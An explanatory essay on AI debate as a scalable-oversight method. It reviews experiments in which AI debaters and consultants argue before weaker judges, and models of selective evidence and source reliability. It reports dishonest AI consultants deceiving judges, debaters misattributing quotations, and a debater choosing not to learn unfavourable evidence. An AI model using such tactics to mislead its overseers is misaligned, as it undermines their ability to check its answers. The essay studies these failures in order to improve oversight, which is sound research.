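# Does truth keep its advantage in AI debate when the evidence comes from sources of uncertain reliability?

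## Debate, its judges, and the advantage truth gets from a single hidden text

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge who knows less than either system reads the exchange and picks an answer or states how probable each answer is. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided.

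Debate is needed because of the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This works while the raters can tell true answers from false ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that once raters cannot do this, training rewards answers that merely sound true. Debate helps the rater by adding an equally well-informed opponent that gains by exposing whatever is false in the first system's case. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a system trained to win debates should learn to avoid claims that its opponent can refute, and a judge who would never have found an error alone only has to recognise it when the opponent points it out.

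To test whether the opponent makes a difference, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer the experimenter assigns. That answer is wrong half of the time. The judge can question the consultant but hears no opposing argument. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of learning from human feedback, with an expert who is deliberately dishonest in half of the sessions. The even split also gives the judge the same 50/50 starting odds as in a debate.

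### Two measures of the truth advantage

What matters for supervision is the truth advantage: how much better the side arguing for the true answer does with the judge than the side arguing for the false one. Most experimenters have measured it by judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong thing to count, and propose the agent score difference in its place. They treat the judge's confidence in an agent's answer as that agent's score, and subtract the score the agent would earn by arguing for the false answer from the score it would earn by arguing for the true one:

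agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that. The two come from different sessions, so they need not add up to one. In the example that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give, the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent tells the truth and 0.6 when it lies, so the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. If forced to choose, this judge would side with the agent both times and be right in half of the sessions. Judge accuracy would therefore not show that the agent does a little better by telling the truth than by lying.

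Their main objection to judge accuracy as a measure is a thought experiment called OpenTrust, in which the AI system chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly choose truthfully (Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct side on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems), so the judge would appear highly accurate without anyone having supervised anything. The agent score difference under OpenTrust is zero, because the judge would have believed a lie just as fully. They also object to the comparison with consultancy. If debate beats consultancy on accuracy, that shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time, which is worth knowing but easy to achieve.

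The choice of measure makes no difference in one common format, where two copies of the same model write their arguments simultaneously. The judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is treated as "the agent", so p(false) is 1 − p(true), and the agent score difference rises and falls with the judge's own score. For example, a judge who puts 0.8 on the true answer yields log(0.8) − log(0.2), about 1.39. In practice Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer a version based on the Brier score, the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, because the log score becomes infinite when a judge is certain and wrong. Their version is twice the gap between p(true) and p(false). In a small trial with 100 arithmetic questions, where some of the agents had a calculator and the judge had none, debate gave the largest agent score difference of the protocols they compared, and consultancy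 did worse than a judge who heard no argument.

### One debate about one story

The best-known successes of debate all come from hidden-text debates, a special case in which the debaters can read a document that settles the question but the judge cannot. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) includes several transcripts from its experiment, one of which illustrates the procedure well.

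The text is a science-fiction story from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The question is who a character named Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy named Eddie. In answer A, which is correct, she goes with him on a prospecting hike that turns up no radioactivity, and they have lunch. In answer B, she goes on a hike during which he teaches her all about isotopes. Two copies of a language model each receive the story and one of the answers. In each of three rounds, each copy writes an argument of at most 150 words without seeing what the other is writing in that round.

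Each debater puts its quotations between tags. A program removes the punctuation from the quotation and the story, converts both to lower case, and checks whether the quotation appears in the story. It labels the quotation as verified if it does and unverified if it doesn't. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. The program doesn't check text in ordinary quotation marks without the tags, and the judge must treat that text as unverified too.

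In the opening round, debater A quotes passages in which Eddie insists there must be uranium nearby, gives up after searching for most of a morning, and suggests that they eat their sandwiches and go home. Debater B quotes Eddie's long explanation of how atomic scientists make certain elements radioactive. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence for B. A replies that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. B responds by quoting more of the explanation, about chain reactions, and in the last round resorts to claiming that Teena's education runs through the whole story. The human judge put 85% on A, citing the dinner conversation.

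Debater A disputed when Eddie's lecture takes place, but not that it is in the story. The mother's request decided the debate. B had good reason to leave that line out, but A could find it because both were reading the same few thousand words. Khan and colleagues remark that a lone consultant could easily have produced convincing quotations for either answer.

Even here, the check on quotations does not always lead the judge to the right answer. In another of their transcripts, the question is what a man named Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul is looking for a source of protein, while the narrator scouts for thrill-seeking tourists. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's words and attributed them to Paul. The debater with the right answer objected, but kept repeating a quotation that did not show who was speaking. The judge gave the wrong answer a 55% probability,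 partly because the display had highlighted the whole passage as a quotation. A slightly longer extract, starting with the narrator's question to Paul, would have shown who was speaking.

### What the hidden-text experiments found

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. They produced 413 debates and consultancies on hard QuALITY questions. The judge decided when to stop and received a small penalty for each extra round, so that nobody could win by slowly revealing the whole story. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as debater and as consultant. Khan and colleagues used language models for every debater. In their strongest set-up, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen candidate arguments for each turn, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. The researchers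 tested this set-up on model judges and on 21 human judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the final phase.

| Set-up | Debate | Consultancy | Judge with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
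| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo debaters, model judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The case for debate was built on these figures, though much stronger models have since replaced all the ones involved. The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and the judges saw only 3.5% of the story. Without an opponent, dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it.

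GPT-4 did not fit the pattern in 2023, probably because it was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at lying. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies were right 87% of the time when the consultant was dishonest and only 74% of the time when it was honest. Later results fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among twenty debaters of different strength and found that debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. Judges were also more accurate after debates between strong debaters, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The debate result is probably the most encouraging in the early literature, because it suggests that pressure to win would favour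 the truth, but it comes from debates in which a program had checked the debaters' quotations.

Much of debate's success seems to come from checking quotations. Khan and colleagues removed one component at a time, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, since the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they could quote but not argue, accuracy rose above the level of the full format. Free argument therefore helped the side with the wrong answer on balance, but Khan and colleagues kept it because it is more natural for human readers. When they surveyed their human judges, 81% of those who replied said that they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the side with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly.

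In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. Six of these had no hidden text, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate still beat consultancy on these six, but judges weaker than the debaters did at most slightly better after reading a debate than when they answered alone. From the QuALITY results, they concluded that the judges' accuracy seemed to come more from verifying quotations than from the argument, and they doubted that people supervising very capable systems would have such a tool.

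### Three conditions, and a question about dishwashers

A program that compares strings is a very modest instrument. It could do so much in these experiments because three conditions held.

Both debaters had the same single, finite text, so each could supply whatever the other left out. If one claimed that the story contained no support for the opposing answer, the other could test that claim against the text. Debater B was caught this way in the argument about Teena.

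The source text counted as true. The stories are fiction, so there is no fact about when Eddie explained isotopes beyond what the author wrote. Michael and colleagues accordingly describe certified quotations as ground-truth evidence. Khan and colleagues limit their results to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is correct.

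Khan and colleagues used only questions for which every annotator who had read the story without a time limit chose the same answer and called the question answerable and unambiguous. They therefore knew in advance that the text settled each question, and they could mark each verdict right or wrong against an answer key. The key still had flaws, and debaters in the experiment of Michael and colleagues rated the official answer as arguable or worse in about 13% of cases. The judge's real task was to work out which answer the question's author had in mind.

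Someone might ask a search engine whether a dishwasher uses less water than washing up by hand. In a debate on this question, one debater could quote a manufacturer's claim that the machine uses a fraction of the water, while the other quotes a blogger who measured the water she used at her own sink and found the opposite. The program confirms that both quotations are accurate, but the judge still can't tell which answer is right.

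A debate that draws on the web has no single source. No debater has read the whole web, so neither can assure the judge that no better test exists, and five news articles that agree with the manufacturer may all be copies of one press release. A claim also doesn't count as true just because it appears on a page. The manufacturer has machines to sell, and the blogger may have measured carelessly. A string match establishes only that the words are in the source (authenticity), not how probable it is that they are true (reliability). There is no answer key either, because the right answer depends on the machine, how full it is and whether the person at the sink leaves the tap running. If the judge ends at 75% for the dishwasher, an experimenter has no agreed answer to check the verdict against, and so can't calculate judge accuracy or the agent score difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues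 concede that mechanisms that do well in their tests may do so only where ground truth is available.

Michael and colleagues anticipated part of this. They warn that debate "might have different properties" on political or ethical questions and on those that "draw on much larger bodies of scientific or domain knowledge", and they did not test it "in the presence of strong preexisting views". Their judges had not read the stories being debated, so they had little basis for a prior opinion, and in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People do have opinions about dishwashers, and firmer ones about COVID-19 and climate change.

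## What an authentic quotation proves when its source may be wrong

In 2022 a team at DeepMind extended verified quotations from the closed document to the web. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a language model that answers a question and supports the answer with a passage from a page found through Google Search. Whenever the model starts a quotation, the software lets it write only words that continue an exact passage from a retrieved page, so every quotation is authentic. Geoffrey Irving, who had co-written the original proposal for AI debate, was on the team.

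Human raters checked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. They were told to count an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true. On a set of fact-seeking questions, 80% of the answers passed both tests. Menick and colleagues then tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers with reference answers instead of the quotations, they judged only 22.2% both true and informative. The underlying model, which quoted nothing, scored 21.2% on the same measure. Its answers were literally truthful more often than GopherCite's (31.0% against 22.4%) but less often informative.

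When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The format is partly responsible, because a model that must support every answer with a quotation has nothing to quote for the true answer if no one has written a page denying that Red Bull makes wings grow.

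Menick and colleagues describe two ways a genuine quotation can mislead. First, the page it comes from may be wrong. Restricting the model to approved sources would not solve this, they argue, because even Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and no approved list would cover every claim of interest. Second, the quotation may be accurate but selective, for example if it comes from a study that several later studies failed to replicate. They propose countering this kind of cherry-picking with an opponent, as in debate, who could quote the failed replications. More tentatively, they suggest debate as one of several ways to help people judge how reliable a source is. How much an opponent can help with either problem depends on how much a quotation should change the judge's belief.

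### How far one source should move the judge

A judge who reasons by Bayes' rule starts with some odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a source is right with probability r and otherwise says the opposite. If the claim is true, the source supports it with probability r. If the claim is false, the source supports it with probability 1 − r. So when the source supports the claim:

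new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

If a source is right 90% of the time (r = 0.9), the likelihood ratio is 9, and a judge who began at even odds ends at a probability of 90%. With r = 0.6, the ratio is 1.5 and the same judge ends at 60%. A source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1 and should not change the judge's probability.

Without a string match, the judge has to allow that the debater may have made the quotation up. A debater could do that just as easily for a false answer as for a true one, so an unchecked quotation has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A match removes this doubt, and under the formula the ratio can then rise as high as r/(1 − r). In a hidden-text debate r is effectively 1, so the ratio has no upper limit and a single well-chosen quotation can settle the question. On the web r is lower, and the judge has to estimate it.

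The debaters can argue about the judge's estimate of a source's reliability. If the judge thinks the reliability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, the judge should use the average, 0.7, and a judge who began at even odds should move to 70%. The debater who quoted the source will try to move the judge towards 90%, and the opponent will try to move the judge towards 50%, although both accept that the quotation is authentic. But they need evidence about the source's reliability too, such as a record of past errors or a disclosure of who paid for a test, and they will find it on other pages whose reliability is also uncertain, a regress that never arises in a hidden-text debate.

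Real sources usually err more often in one direction than the other. A dishwasher manufacturer would probably advertise that its machine saves water whether or not it does. Say it would always make the claim if it were true, and nine times out of ten if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so a judge who starts at 50% should move to just under 53%. If the same manufacturer admitted that washing by hand used less water, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would have little reason to say so unless it were true. A judge therefore needs to know what the source would have said if the facts had been different, as well as how often it is right.

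The judge can multiply the likelihood ratios of several sources only if the sources' errors are independent. The table gives some cases for a judge who starts at even odds.

| Evidence for a claim | Likelihood ratio | Judge ends at |
|---|---|---|
| One source, r = 0.9 | 9 | 90% |
| One source, r = 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Two independent sources, r = 0.6 each | 2.25 | 69% |
| A source with r = 0.6 and a copy of it | 1.5 | 60% |
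| Two sources with r = 0.6, with an even chance that one copied the other | 1.7 | 63% |
| Five independent sources, r = 0.6 each | 7.6 | 88% |
| A source with r = 0.9, contradicted by an independent one with r = 0.6 | 6 | 86% |

A copy adds no evidence because it would match the original whether or not the original was right. In the row with an even chance of copying, if the claim is true, the original supports it with probability 0.6. The other page then agrees with probability 0.8, either because it is a copy (0.5) or because it is independent and right (0.5 × 0.6), so both pages support the claim with probability 0.48. If the claim is false, the original supports it with probability 0.4 and the other page agrees with probability 0.7, which gives 0.28. Both pages are therefore about 1.7 times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false (0.48/0.28).

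If five news articles repeat the manufacturer's press release, and the release has a reliability of 0.6, the judge should be 60% confident in its claim. A judge who mistakes the articles for independent reports will be 88% confident. The quotations would pass a string match whether they came from the release or from independent tests, so the judge has to find out where each article got its information.

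### Five pages out of a hundred

Unlike in the cases so far, each side in a debate chooses what the judge sees. Suppose that a search finds 100 independently written pages on a question with two possible answers, and that each page has a 0.7 probability of giving the right one. About 70 pages will then be right and about 30 wrong. An advocate reads them all and quotes five that support its side, and a program confirms that the quotations are genuine.

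A judge who mistakes these five pages for a random sample multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 for each page. Together the pages multiply the odds by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, which raises the judge's confidence from 50% to 98.6%. An advocate for the false answer can do the same, because about 30 pages support that answer and the advocate is practically certain to find five of them. The judge therefore ends up 98.6% sure of whichever answer the experimenter assigned to the advocate, and in consultancy that answer is wrong half of the time.

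The judge should ask how probable it is that an advocate looking for agreement could find five pages that agree among a hundred, but instead asks how probable it is that five pages would agree. The probability that the advocate could find them is almost 1 whichever answer is true, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and a judge who understands this stays at 50%. People seem to find this kind of correction hard. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, Esponda and Vespa (2015) designed a laboratory experiment in which anyone who understood sample selection could easily allow for it, and found that essentially no subject did so optimally.

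If a second advocate quotes five pages for the other answer, the naive judge multiplies the odds by 69, then divides them by 69, and returns to 50%. A sophisticated judge would have reached the same probability after hearing just one advocate, but the naive judge needed an opponent to get there.

Adding an opposing advocate improves the judge's calibration. The judge's average Brier score is about 0.49 with one advocate, because half of its near-certain verdicts are wrong, and 0.25 with two. But the truth advantage is zero in both cases. With one advocate, the judge gives 98.6% to whichever answer the advocate argues for, true or false. With two, it gives each answer 50%, so it avoids a confident mistake but still can't tell which answer is true.

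The evidence itself is sound. If the judge drew ten of the pages at random, they would split seven to three on average. With that split, the odds in favor of the right answer would be (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the judge would be 97% sure of it. The five-page limit hides the split because both sides can find five pages to quote. If each side could quote 40, the advocate for the false answer would run out at about 30, and a judge who just counted pages would pick the true answer. But a larger quota would also give advocates a reason to pad it with copies.

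A debater could tell the judge that 70 of the 100 pages agree with its answer, and no quotation from any of the pages can verify that. Menick and colleagues recognised this problem in 2022 and gave the example "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". They thought that debate could handle some claims that a short quotation cannot support, but that statistical claims like this one would need stronger protocols. An opponent who has read the same 100 pages can dispute the count, but the judge then cannot choose between the two counts without a random sample or a program that does the counting. Even a correct count can mislead if the pages are not independent. If the 70 pages all reprint one press release, they count as one page, and 30 independent pages on the other side outweigh them. To make progress, the debaters have to argue about how the whole pool divides,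 where the pages came from and which ones copied others.

An economic model of civil trials supports a more optimistic conclusion. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, imagine a jury that starts with biased beliefs and mistakes selected evidence for a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. Much of the difference is probably because these litigants pay to produce evidence, whereas the advocates in the example above could read all 100 pages for free. Suppose instead that each advocate can read only 20 randomly drawn pages and quotes every one that helps. On average, the advocate for the true answer will have 14 quotations and the other six. Even a naive judge would then be more than 99% sure of the right answer.

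So a naive judge can learn the truth from two selective advocates if the false answer is harder to support and the judge can see the effects of that difficulty. In an AI debate, a model may be able to read 100 pages with little more effort than 20, and a short word limit restricts both sides to the same small number of quotations. The debate is then probably closer to the five-page example than to the civil trial.

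### Why opposed advocates can lead a judge to the right decision

The idea that interested parties will expose one another is much older than AI debate, and economists have worked out when it holds. The classic paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), deals with parties who have verifiable information and try to influence someone else's decision.

In this literature, a verifiable message is a set of possible states of the world that includes the true one, and a speaker may send any such message. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) takes this definition from Milgrom and Roberts. Suppose that a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10 and that only the seller knows it. If the quality is 7, the seller may say "7", "at least 5" or "between 1 and 10", but not "at least 8". The seller must tell the truth but may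 withhold any part of it.

Grossman and Milgrom each argued in 1981 that even a single seller may then end up revealing everything. A seller whose product is a 10 will say so, because buyers will buy more of it. Buyers who hear anything vaguer can conclude that the product is not a 10. A seller with a 9 therefore does best to say "9", and the same reasoning continues down the scale until nobody gains by being vague. Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on a buyer who treats silence as bad news. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes such a buyer as drawing conclusions "from both what is said and what is left unsaid".

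Ali and colleagues list several known obstacles to unravelling, including disclosure costs, naive buyers and uncertainty about whether the seller has any evidence. The last is a serious problem on the web. If a debater cites no controlled trial of dishwashers, the judge can't tell whether the debater is hiding an unfavourable trial or nobody has run one.

The argument can also fail if the buyer has only two options, as Titova and Zhang point out. Suppose all ten quality levels are equally likely and the buyer will buy if the expected quality is at least 6. Every seller with a 3 or better says "at least 3". The average quality is then 6.5, so the buyer buys, and ends up with some 3s, 4s and 5s that a fully informed buyer would have refused. Sellers with good products have no reason to be more precise, because they make the sale anyway. A debate judge who must pick one of two answers is in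 the same position. A judge who reports a probability is harder to satisfy with vague statements, because a debater gains from every extra percentage point.

A competitor can fix this. Suppose the product is a 4, and a competitor who also knows this wants the buyer to refuse it. The seller says "at least 3", the competitor says "at most 5", and the buyer only has to combine the two statements to see that the product isn't worth buying. The buyer doesn't need to be suspicious of either party or know what a vague answer usually conceals. Whenever the buyer is about to make the wrong decision, one of the two parties would gain by revealing the truth, and the rules always allow it to.

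Milgrom and Roberts find that a sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition between the parties. For a decision-maker who is naive or poorly informed, competition is generally insufficient. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and sophistication. AI debate is designed to have this opposition, since one side wins whenever the other loses. The hidden-text experiments also counted their source text as true, so they came close to the conditions under which competition should work best.

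Lipman and Seppi later found, in *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), that the truth can come out in full even when speakers can prove very little of what they know. They gave trials and political debates as examples. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), they looked for rules that lead a decision-maker to full and correct conclusions without much knowledge of the speakers' preferences or strategies. They write that surprisingly little proof is needed when the decision-maker knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict. Lipman's *Language and Economics* (2002) sets out a simplified version in which both debaters know the truth and neither debater's preference about the decision depends on it. This also describes AI debaters who argue for assigned answers.

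Menick and colleagues discuss the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. No short quotation can establish this, because that would require a list of every president's occupations. They suggest that in a debate, the claim counts as supported if the opponent fails to produce evidence against it. The debater defending it does not have to prove anything, but the judge needs to know that the opponent would have named such a president if there had been one.

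### When a genuine document can be false

The judge's rule about presidents fails if the opponent finds a satirical article describing a president's years in an AI laboratory. The quotation is authentic, so a string match will accept it, and the judge rules against a true claim. Lack of evidence was informative when only a real counterexample could pass the check. Once false documents can pass too, a debater may have something to quote whichever answer is true. About 30 of the 100 pages in the pool contradict the truth.

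The assumption that a message must contain the true state fails here, because a string match enforces it only for messages about what the pages say, not for messages about the world. At best, competition between two debaters who know all the pages could show the judge everything in them, but the judge would still have to decide how far to believe the pages. If the only evidence on a question is one source that is right 60% of the time, full disclosure leaves the judge 60% confident in that source's answer, however well the debaters argue.

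In *Competition in costly talk*, Vaccari (2023) models two senders with opposed interests who both know the true state, which is a number. A decision-maker should choose one option if that number is positive and the other if it is negative. Each sender reports a number and incurs a penalty only if the report is false. The penalty grows with the report's distance from the truth.

Vaccari finds that when senders can misreport but face a penalty for doing so, only part of the information reaches the decision-maker. The decision-maker would learn everything if false reports were impossible, as in the work of Milgrom and Roberts, and nothing if they carried no penalty. Each sender sometimes reports truthfully and sometimes exaggerates, so the decision-maker can't simply correct for a known amount of exaggeration. When the senders recommend different options, the decision-maker knows that at least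 one is misreporting and that the truth lies between the two numbers. If the senders are evenly matched, the best response is to follow the more extreme report, which sometimes leads to the wrong choice. In other equilibria the decision-maker always chooses correctly, but these require the decision-maker to explain an unexpected report by supposing that a sender deliberately harmed itself, and they do not survive standard tests of robustness.

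A debater on the web doesn't falsify anything when it quotes a mistaken page, so the costs in Vaccari's model aren't exactly the costs of a debate. The closest equivalent is the effort of finding a page that supports the debater's claim. That effort is probably greater for a wild falsehood than for a small exaggeration, and for some questions it will be close to zero. The dishwasher debater can choose from hundreds of pages in favour of hand-washing, while a debater who wants a page denying that Paris is in France will have to search for longer. On this reading, truth should keep more of its advantage where convincing false documents are scarce, and lose it where interested parties have already published many. Vaccari cites industry-funded research that keeps the public in doubt about health risks as an example of the behaviour he is modelling.

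He also has a more encouraging result, that when one sender has more to lose by misreporting, the other sender reveals more too. A penalty for relying on a source that turns out to be wrong might therefore make both debaters more careful, even if the judge can impose it on only one.

In all of these models of competition, both speakers know the full truth, but debaters on the web know only what they have looked up. Escudé (2023), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a single sender who starts out as ignorant as the receiver and decides in private what to find out. The sender's findings limit what it can say, to a degree that ranges from full verifiability to none. As long as the sender can prove some news better than what the receiver already believed, it ends up disclosing everything it has learned. It influences the receiver by choosing what not to learn. A debater could do the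 same by ending its search once it has found five good pages, and it would then have nothing to hide if the judge asked what else it had read.

Escudé also finds that the best rule of proof for the receiver is to treat only conclusive good news as credible and all weaker evidence as unverifiable. The sender then has a reason to find out the whole truth, because nothing less will help its case. A judge could apply this rule to a story in which one sentence settles the matter. But no debater could satisfy it on a question like the one about dishwashers, where even the best available test has a reliability below 1.

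## Language-model debates over retrieved documents that conflict

When a language model answers a question from the web, a search program selects the evidence it sees, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model first turns the question into one or more queries. For each query, a search engine, or a program that matches passages by meaning, returns a ranked list, and the top few passages go into the model's prompt. Each step can miss important evidence. The query may be badly worded, or the decisive page may rank eleventh when the program keeps ten. If several agents (copies of a model with separate instructions) share the work, the decisive passage may go to one and not to another, whereas both debaters in the hidden-text experiments had the full text.

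Researchers have built many systems in which agents discuss retrieved pages, and they call nearly all of them "multi-agent debate". The name covers two different protocols. In adversarial debate, each agent argues for an assigned side and a judge decides, as in the original 2018 proposal. In cooperative debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually until they agree. A cooperative system's accuracy shows how often the group ends up with the right answer. Only adversarial debate can reveal whether a false answer is harder to defend than a true one, because in cooperative debate no agent has to defend a false answer.

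### One agent for each document

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADAM-RAG, a cooperative system for questions on which the search results disagree. Sometimes the results disagree even though each is correct. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, a page about the basketball player gives 1963 and a page about a professor of the same name gives 1956. A good answer should include both dates but leave out the 1998 on a third page, which contains misinformation.

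MADAM-RAG gives each page to a separate copy of the same language model, which answers from that page alone. A view found on only one page therefore gets its own agent, whereas a model reading all the pages in one long prompt could overlook it if several other pages agreed. An aggregator, also a call to the model, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. The agents read this, reread their own pages, and keep or change their answers. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. In the Jordan example, the agents that answered 1963 and 1956 keep their dates because the dates concern different people, while the agent that answered 1998 can't justify its date when challenged.

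Wang and colleagues used FaithEval, where some documents contain planted errors, and AmbigDocs, where several people or things share a name. They also made RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that combines both problems and adds irrelevant pages. They created false documents by replacing the right answer in a real page with a plausible wrong one. They counted a response as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one. The table gives the percentage of correct responses with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Astute RAG, one of the baselines, groups documents by the answers they support, adds information the model generates without the documents, and picks the group that looks most reliable.

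| Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| All documents in one prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |

MADAM-RAG's gain is large on FaithEval but nearly disappears on RAMDocs, which is the closest of the three datasets to a real search. On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 31.0% with no documents, 21.0% with all the documents in one prompt, and 38.5% with MADAM-RAG. When Wang and colleagues added up to three false documents to questions that had two true ones, every method lost accuracy, but MADAM-RAG stayed ahead.

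Most of the benefit seems to come from combining the answers rather than discussing them. On FaithEval, the aggregator improved accuracy by 19 points, while extra rounds of discussion improved it by 5.3. This is not surprising, because if one agent has a page with the right date and another has a page with the wrong date, more discussion can't reveal which page someone altered unless other pages or the model's own memory favour one of them. The results also don't measure whether truth has an advantage in debate, since every agent is free to abandon its page.

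### Two sides and a moderator

In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used adversarial debate to check claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. In one of their examples, an earlier single-model system rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. It relied on a page that gave 36% for 2008, although it had also retrieved a more recent page that gave 52%. An opponent with the same pages could have pointed out the more recent figure.

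In their system, DebateCV, an affirmative debater and a negative debater receive the same evidence. The affirmative debater opens with arguments for the claim, and the negative debater replies with counter-evidence or other explanations. After each round, a moderator summarises the arguments and identifies the points in dispute. Once the arguments stop changing, the moderator ends the debate and gives a verdict with a justification. The four possible verdicts are that the claim is supported, that it is refuted, that there is not enough evidence, and that the evidence conflicts or is cherry-picked. Neither debater argues for the last two, so the moderator's accuracy reflects both how often the true side wins and how well the moderator recognises that neither side should win.

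He and colleagues tested DebateCV on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection drawn from 50 fact-checking organisations. They gave it the fact-checkers' evidence, evidence that a program had retrieved from about 1,000 online sources per claim, or no evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Method | Fact-checkers' evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
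| GPT-4o alone | 64.2 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o, majority of three | 71.2 | 54.4 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o, cooperating agents | 75.2 | 57.0 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o as untrained moderator | 75.8 | 57.4 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone, trained on verdicts | 80.4 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as trained moderator | 83.4 | 72.0 | 65.0 |

With retrieved evidence, debate before an untrained GPT-4o moderator beat cooperation by 0.4 percentage points, or two claims out of 500. Even a near tie is a good result for debate, because its debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker than the GPT-4o copies that cooperated. But in supervision, the debaters know more than the judge. The test with the small Llama-3.1-8B as untrained moderator is closer to that situation. Llama reached 53.4% with the GPT-4o-mini debate, against 45.6% alone. The gain could come from debate, or simply from having a stronger model read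 the evidence first.

The best results needed a trained moderator. He et al. ran debates on 3,068 claims with known verdicts and trained the moderator on the 2,148 it had judged correctly. For the other 920, a separate model, given the right verdict, wrote a justification for it from the transcript, and the moderator learned to prefer this to its own answer. The trained moderator beat a single model trained on verdicts by 3.0 points with the fact-checkers' evidence, 1.8 with retrieved evidence, and 7.4 with no evidence. If it had mainly become better at weighing evidence, it should have gained most when it had evidence. It may partly have learned what sort of claim fact-checkers tend to reject. The training also requires known verdicts, which won't be available for the questions where supervisors most need help.

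Without this training, the Llama moderator often wrongly declared the evidence conflicting or cherry-picked instead of taking a side. It did so at a rate of 26.2%, about twice the rate of the same model working alone. He and colleagues suggest that the moderator tended to agree with both debaters. Training reduced the rate to 1.5%.

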